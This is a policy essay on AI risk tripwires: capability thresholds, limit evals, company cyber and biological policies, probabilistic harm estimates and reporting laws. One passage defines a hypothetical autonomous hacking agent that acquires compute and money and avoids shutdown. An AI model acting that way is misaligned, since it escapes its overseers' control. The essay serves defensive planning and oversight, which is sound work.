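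Scores can reward the belief that nothing will change. Suppose an event happens in only the last of ten quarters. A forecaster who says 5 percent every time averages about 0.09, while one who says 30 percent every time averages 0.13. The first gets the better (lower) score despite being almost sure that the one important event would not happen. A team should therefore score many different questions, including some about smaller, earlier changes, and look separately at how each forecaster did in the quarters when something changed.

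## Setting tripwires that lead to action

A tripwire is a threshold that people set in advance, along with the action they will take when it is crossed. If an analyst raises a probability from 10 to 67 percent, nothing changes for defenders unless people have agreed what to do at 67 percent. Without a tripwire, people have to argue again about whether each new piece of evidence is serious enough, and those who would have to pay for the response take part in the argument.

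AI developers began publishing tripwires in late 2023. Most were what Karnofsky (2024) calls if-then commitments in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay release or further development until they are.

### Karnofsky's six capabilities

Karnofsky looks for capabilities that meet five conditions. There must be a believable way for the capability to cause harm. The risk must be hard to reduce, because a developer can adopt easy protections at once and needs no tripwire for them. The potential damage without protection must be enormous, with a real chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The capability must be described clearly enough to design a test around, and it must have some chance of arriving fairly soon.

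The condition about difficulty is useful to defenders too. The manufacturer with a forgotten server in its warehouse can disconnect it this afternoon, whatever AI can do. Paying people to answer alarms all night is expensive, so the company should decide in advance what evidence would justify it. The condition about damage is less useful to defenders. A gang that blackmails thirty law firms does nothing like $10 billion of damage, so most organisations need lower tripwires than the six that Karnofsky proposes:

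1. An AI adviser gives a non-expert a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.
2. AI raises several moderately funded state weapons programmes to the level of a top team of experts in 2023.
3. AI makes professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, far more effective for the money.
4. AI raises a moderately funded state's hacking operations to the level of the best intelligence services.
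5. AI greatly speeds up the discovery or exploitation of valuable unknown software flaws.
6. AI does the work of a leading company's AI researchers at a similar cost, or greatly speeds up AI progress in some other way.

Karnofsky calls the list a sketch that further analysis may overturn. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.

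The proposal pairs these capabilities with "limit evals", the hardest tests that evaluators could in principle run within a year or so. For the biological adviser, the limit eval would test whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes might still be no help to a real attacker, but no practical test would be left to show this. Karnofsky therefore argues that the developer should assume the capability may exist and act. Limit evals also make quicker tests useful. If a model can't explain a step that the amateur would need, it would very probably fail the full test, so evaluators don't have to spend eight weeks in a laboratory running it.

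The latest evidence mostly concerns one of the two cyber tripwires, the one about unknown flaws. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in testing, and VulnCheck believes that AI helped researchers find most of the additional flaws published in 2026. Karnofsky's limit eval would measure how much faster vulnerability researchers found and exploited flaws when given a new model. The 2026 figures don't come from such a controlled test, and many published flaws are of little value to attackers. Still, the number of published flaws more than doubled within a year, so models have probably crossed this tripwire.

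The damage has not grown on the same scale. Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026, but the increase was smaller than the increase in published flaws. Karnofsky allowed for this, noting that software makers might use the capability mainly to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them. The danger would be valuable exploits multiplying faster than defenders could respond. For scale, Karnofsky cites an estimate that NotPetya, which relied largely on two existing hacking tools, caused $10 billion of damage.

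Evidence on the broader cyber tripwire is thinner. AISI's Zero Energy results come from a network without defenders and don't show what a model would add to a state's hacking unit. In Karnofsky's test, people like the staff of such a unit would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. Evaluators would then compare the results with what the best intelligence services have achieved.

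### What the companies have committed to

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, sets out the cyber thresholds of six members as of January 2026 in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Three of those thresholds appear below, alongside the same companies' biological thresholds from policies of 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Cyber threshold | Biological threshold |
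|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically. Critical: builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats (2024) |
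| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons (2025) |

Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that other companies' responses vary widely. Some developers focus on limiting who can use a model or on preventing its theft. Others rely on testing and monitoring, or on training the model to refuse and filtering its output. The paper lists no risk level for Anthropic's cyber threshold, so it is less clear what should happen when a model crosses it.

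OpenAI has declared that GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical, the company's highest cyber threshold, and released the model with safeguards. The rating therefore did not prevent the release, but it made the quality of the safeguards much more important. Outsiders cannot judge that quality from the rating.

In biology, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. Both companies acted before they had proof, as Karnofsky recommends. Anthropic now treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help people make known biological or chemical weapons.

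The US government is also setting a threshold. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The results determine when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers would find it harder to train a model to pass a secret test, but outsiders can't see where the government has set the threshold or whether it has changed.

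### Choosing what to measure

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a threshold can measure computing power, capabilities, outcomes or risk. Officials can easily count the computing power used to train a model, but a model that used more is not necessarily more dangerous. Capabilities are more closely related to the danger but harder to measure. Outcomes, such as an automated break-in at a fully patched company, are more closely related still, but testers have to invent a realistic scenario. Ideally, a threshold should measure risk, meaning the likelihood and size of the harm, but risk is the hardest to estimate.

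Most companies have chosen to base their tripwires on capabilities, and their cyber thresholds are usually variations on two basic ones. A model crosses the first if it enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, which is close to a measure of wider access. It crosses the second if it carries out entire attacks by itself, which is a measure of autonomy and may only save an attacker wages.

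Neither threshold fits the attackers who have gained most so far. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that company policies focus on unskilled people and generally leave out skilled, well-funded groups. The group in Hunan that included two students fits neither description. A test with complete beginners could miss how a model helps people who already know how to choose a target and notice the model's mistakes.

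Jackson and colleagues criticise the company thresholds for relying on undefined terms such as "significant" and "meaningful". They also object that many thresholds compare a new model only with earlier ones, which can hide a gradual increase. Their last criticism is that the thresholds treat risk as yes-or-no, although a model just below a cut-off is almost as dangerous as one just above it.

A few companies have used numbers. Magic, which develops AI for programming, set its threshold at a tenfold drop in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. One of Meta's scenarios involves flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month, on average, to find. Both figures are debatable, but an outside tester could at least try to check them.

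Jackson and colleagues want to go further and estimate the probability of harm, using a Bayesian network. In this kind of diagram, each box stands for something uncertain, such as how many deceptive emails get past a filter, and arrows show which boxes affect which others. Each box holds probabilities, and new evidence about one changes the estimates for those connected to it. In a case study of phishing, the team examines how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice of targets, the attackers' infrastructure and the volume of attacks, and how defenders can use AI.

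A simplified, invented example shows why this is helpful. Suppose criminals send a company 10,000 deceptive emails a month. Filters let 20 percent through, 2 percent of those fool somebody into giving away a password, and 25 percent of the affected accounts have no second login step:

10,000 × 0.20 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 10 break-ins a month

If AI makes each message 4.5 times as likely to succeed, which is Microsoft's figure for clicks, the company can expect 45 break-ins. If the company then adds a second login step to all but 5 percent of accounts, the number falls to 9. The company is now slightly safer than it was at the start, even though the model writes just as well. A tripwire set at 30 expected break-ins a month would have gone off and then reset, while one based on the model's writing would have stayed crossed regardless of what the company did.

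A full network would use ranges instead of single figures, but many of those ranges would still depend on expert guesses. Defenders can correct guesses about phishing with millions of examples, but for an attack that has never happened, the network mainly helps people see which guess matters most.

### Fully autonomous agents and the first major attack

Some proposals concern much rarer events. Under a definition from March 2026, a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" is an AI system that can attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. It must perform at least as well as ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million. It must also be able to sustain itself, for example by acquiring computing power and money and avoiding shutdown.

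GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run against Zero Energy took about 15 hours, with nobody trying to stop it, so that result falls well short of the definition. A simple extrapolation of earlier progress suggested that agents would meet the definition between 2028 and 2030, but those dates may be too late because the extrapolation was made before Claude Mythos Preview. The definition is more exact than most company thresholds because it specifies people, time and money. But it sets too high a bar for ordinary defence, because criminals who direct an agent at every step can do serious damage long before it can manage without them. It is better suited to governments, which need time to work out how to find and shut down a hidden agent.

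Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what caused it. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack with AI may happen, whether it is cyber, biological or chemical.

One of its co-authors, Stephen Casper, told Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that such an attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This prediction would be easy to "confirm" afterwards, because almost anyone who looks at a closed model that helped terrorists will conclude that its safeguards were poor. To test the prediction fairly, somebody has to define poor safeguards before the attack, for example as safeguards that outside testers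 can get past within a day.

Predictions like these can show where to put tripwires. If open-weight models are a likely route to an attack, governments should test each strong one on the day of its release. The predictions can't serve as tripwires themselves, because they would be confirmed by the attack that a tripwire should help prevent.

### Watching models or watching attackers

| Proposal | What sets it off | What it watches | Best use |
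|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's six capabilities | A model passes a limit eval | The model | Protections that take years to build |
| Company thresholds | Test results and expert judgement | The model | Decisions about release |
| Highly autonomous agent | A system matches ten skilled hackers for months | The model | National planning |
| Phishing network of Jackson and colleagues | Estimated harm passes a chosen level | Models, attackers and defences | Frequent attacks with good data |
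| Belfer Center predictions | A major attack happens | Attackers | Deciding where to look |
| Incident-reporting laws | A serious incident happens | Mostly harm | A public record |

Most of these tripwires depend on what a model can do rather than on what attackers have done. That is sensible for biological weapons, since a government can't wait for a rise in attacks that almost never happen, and for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Developers can also test a model whenever they like, but they may never hear about an attack.

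But a capability can exist for years without changing what attackers do, as happened after DARPA's 2016 contest between machines that find software flaws. Tests of one company's model also miss attackers who combine several companies' models with ordinary tools. A tripwire based on real attacks avoids both problems, but it goes off late, and only if somebody notices the attack and knows enough about the attacker.

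Whether a tripwire should rely on test results or on evidence from real attacks depends on how long the response takes and whether anyone can undo it. A company that needs a year to replace an old system should act on test results. A bank that can tighten its login rules in a day can wait for evidence from real attacks. Attacks can also show that a capability threshold is in the wrong place. If small gangs start finding their own zero-days with a model that its developer rated below the threshold, the developer needs a lower threshold or a better test.

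### Writing a usable tripwire

A tripwire should describe an event that two people would recognise independently. It should also name the data source, the person responsible, the deadline, the action and a review date. The two drafts below are invented, one for an AI developer and one for the manufacturer with a few hundred employees.

| Part | AI developer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Within 90 days, investigators confirm two unrelated users who failed at a step of an attack before the company's model completed it against a real victim | AISI reports that a downloadable model has finished Zero Energy, or the company's security firm confirms that an AI agent broke into a similar company overnight |
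| Data source | Account records, with confirmation from the victims | AISI's website, checked every Monday, and the security firm's warnings to clients |
| Person responsible | Head of threat intelligence, or a named deputy | Head of IT, or the finance director |
| Deadline | Five working days to confirm the event, five more to act | 14 days from the report |
| Action | Block that kind of request for unverified users and warn the national cyber agency | Start a contract for outside staff to answer alarms at night and at weekends |
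| Review date | 1 June 2027, or before the next major model if that comes sooner | 1 June 2027 |

The developer's tripwire uses evidence that only a developer is likely to have. It requires two users because investigators might misjudge one person's skill, and the users must be unrelated because two members of the same gang would count as one case. It also requires a victim, so that failed attempts and boasts don't count.

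The manufacturer cannot test models or see what attackers ask them, so it has to rely on an event that somebody else will announce. The action is to add night and weekend cover, because its own security team works only office hours. To meet the 14-day deadline, the manufacturer has to negotiate the contract and approve the money beforehand.

The manufacturer should also check that its tripwire will go off early enough. AISI's earlier comparisons suggest that a downloadable model could finish Zero Energy between March and June 2027. If the company needs six months to arrange night cover, it should start now, because waiting for AISI's report would leave it exposed for most of the year. If AISI has not tested any downloadable models on the range by the review date, the head of IT should record that nobody knows whether one can finish it, not that the company is safe.

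### When acting pays

The cost of acting helps to decide how much evidence a tripwire should require. Suppose a measure costs $2 million and would avert $20 million of losses if attackers have a certain new capability, but would avert nothing if they don't. The measure breaks even on average when

probability of the capability = cost of the measure ÷ loss averted = $2 million ÷ $20 million = 10%

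The company should buy the $2 million measure if the probability is above 10 percent. At 40 percent, the measure would save $8 million on average. The analyst who assessed whether small extortion gangs could find zero-days reached 67 percent, while two others with different starting points reached 27 and 89 percent on the same evidence. All three estimates are above 10 percent, so the analysts should all recommend the measure and don't have to settle their disagreement first.

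The $20 million must be the loss that the measure would prevent. For example, a successful attack might cost a company $80 million. If attackers with the capability had a 50 percent chance of success, and the measure would stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, it would prevent an expected loss of $80 million × 0.5 × 0.5, or $20 million. If the company mistakenly used the full $80 million, it would set its threshold at 2.5 percent and buy far too many protections.

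Waiting can still make sense if better evidence is coming soon. Suppose the $20 million of losses would build up evenly over a year, and a study will settle the question in three months. If p is the probability of the capability, the average gains in millions of dollars are:

- acting now: 20p − 2
- waiting for the study: 13p, because the company would spend $2 million to avert the remaining $15 million only if the capability exists

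Acting now is better when p is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. Between 10 and 29 percent, the company should wait, but only if the study will settle the question. Evidence about AI misuse seldom does, and if no decisive evidence is expected, the threshold for acting goes back to 10 percent.

The loss estimate is often the least reliable number in the calculation. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The prices would still be guesses, but insurers would have a reason to guess carefully because they can lose money if they guess too low. A wide spread between insurers' prices would also show how uncertain the estimate is.

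An AI developer also has to count the harm a restriction does to other people. If it restricts a model that finds software flaws, some defenders will find flaws in their own software later than they otherwise would. Justifying the restriction therefore takes a higher probability than it would if the developer counted only its lost sales.

### How tripwires fail

Vague wording lets people decide what a threshold means after they see the test results. Suppose 17 percent of novices complete a task with a model and 12 percent complete it without one. A safety researcher might call the difference significant, while a manager with a release date in two weeks might not. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers still have to judge what "significant" means and that nobody knows exactly which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a cyber threshold. Amazon avoided this problem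 in its weapons-planning trial by using a numerical rule.

Companies can also move a threshold when a model gets close to it. In 2023, OpenAI's draft policy suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key tasks in cyber operations. The company later dropped this measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. There may have been a good reason, since doubling speed is usually only an efficiency gain. But without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the change improved the policy or just suited the company. A developer can avoid this suspicion by keeping the old threshold in force for any model already in testing. It should also publish both versions and state whether the new model would have crossed the old threshold.

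Replacing a test that has become too easy is different from moving a threshold. AISI was right to build a new range, Zero Energy, once models had nearly completed the older one, but a model's failure on the new range does not give its developer a reason to ignore its success on the old one.

Sometimes nobody reports that a tripwire has gone off. The investigator who notices may report to a manager whose bonus depends on the release, or may assume that a colleague has already passed the news on. During the Morris worm outbreak, many users did not know whom to tell. An organisation can find such problems by running a yearly drill, feeding an invented event into the process and checking whether the action starts before the deadline.

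A tripwire that goes off too often is also likely to fail, because people stop responding. The remedy is to start with an action that causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, such as blocking one kind of request for a week while investigators check the evidence, and to keep the more disruptive action for confirmed cases.

### What incident-reporting laws add

California and New York have made part of this compulsory. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the news site The Paypers, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report. Fines for a first violation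 can reach $1 million.

When a company sets its own tripwires, it often doesn't have to report to an outside authority and faces no penalty for missing the deadline. These laws add both the reporting requirement and the penalty. Whistleblower protection also helps when a manager ignores evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. Jackson and colleagues add that SB 53 requires developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, which should make vague wording harder to defend.

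But the laws will probably reveal little about wider access, because they deal with much larger harms. The Belfer paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Casper told Pazzanese that the team chose these figures partly because some AI laws use them. The French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 organisations did far less harm than that, so California's law would probably not have required Anthropic to report one of the clearest cases of wider access. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 far exceeded the $1 billion threshold but revealed almost nothing about what AI adds to attackers' abilities.

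The duty to report also falls on developers, who can't report what attackers do with a model downloaded to the attackers' own computers. The deadlines are too long to protect other victims. In the PaperCut case, an attacker hit hundreds of organisations four days after the flaws became public, so a report on the fifteenth day would have helped investigators but come too late for those organisations.

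Regulators could fill part of the gap by also asking developers for a quarterly count, without names, of confirmed cases in which a model completed a step of an attack that its user had failed to complete. If several developers used the same definition, a rise at all of them would be hard to attribute to better detection at one company, and officials could set their own tripwire for the total.
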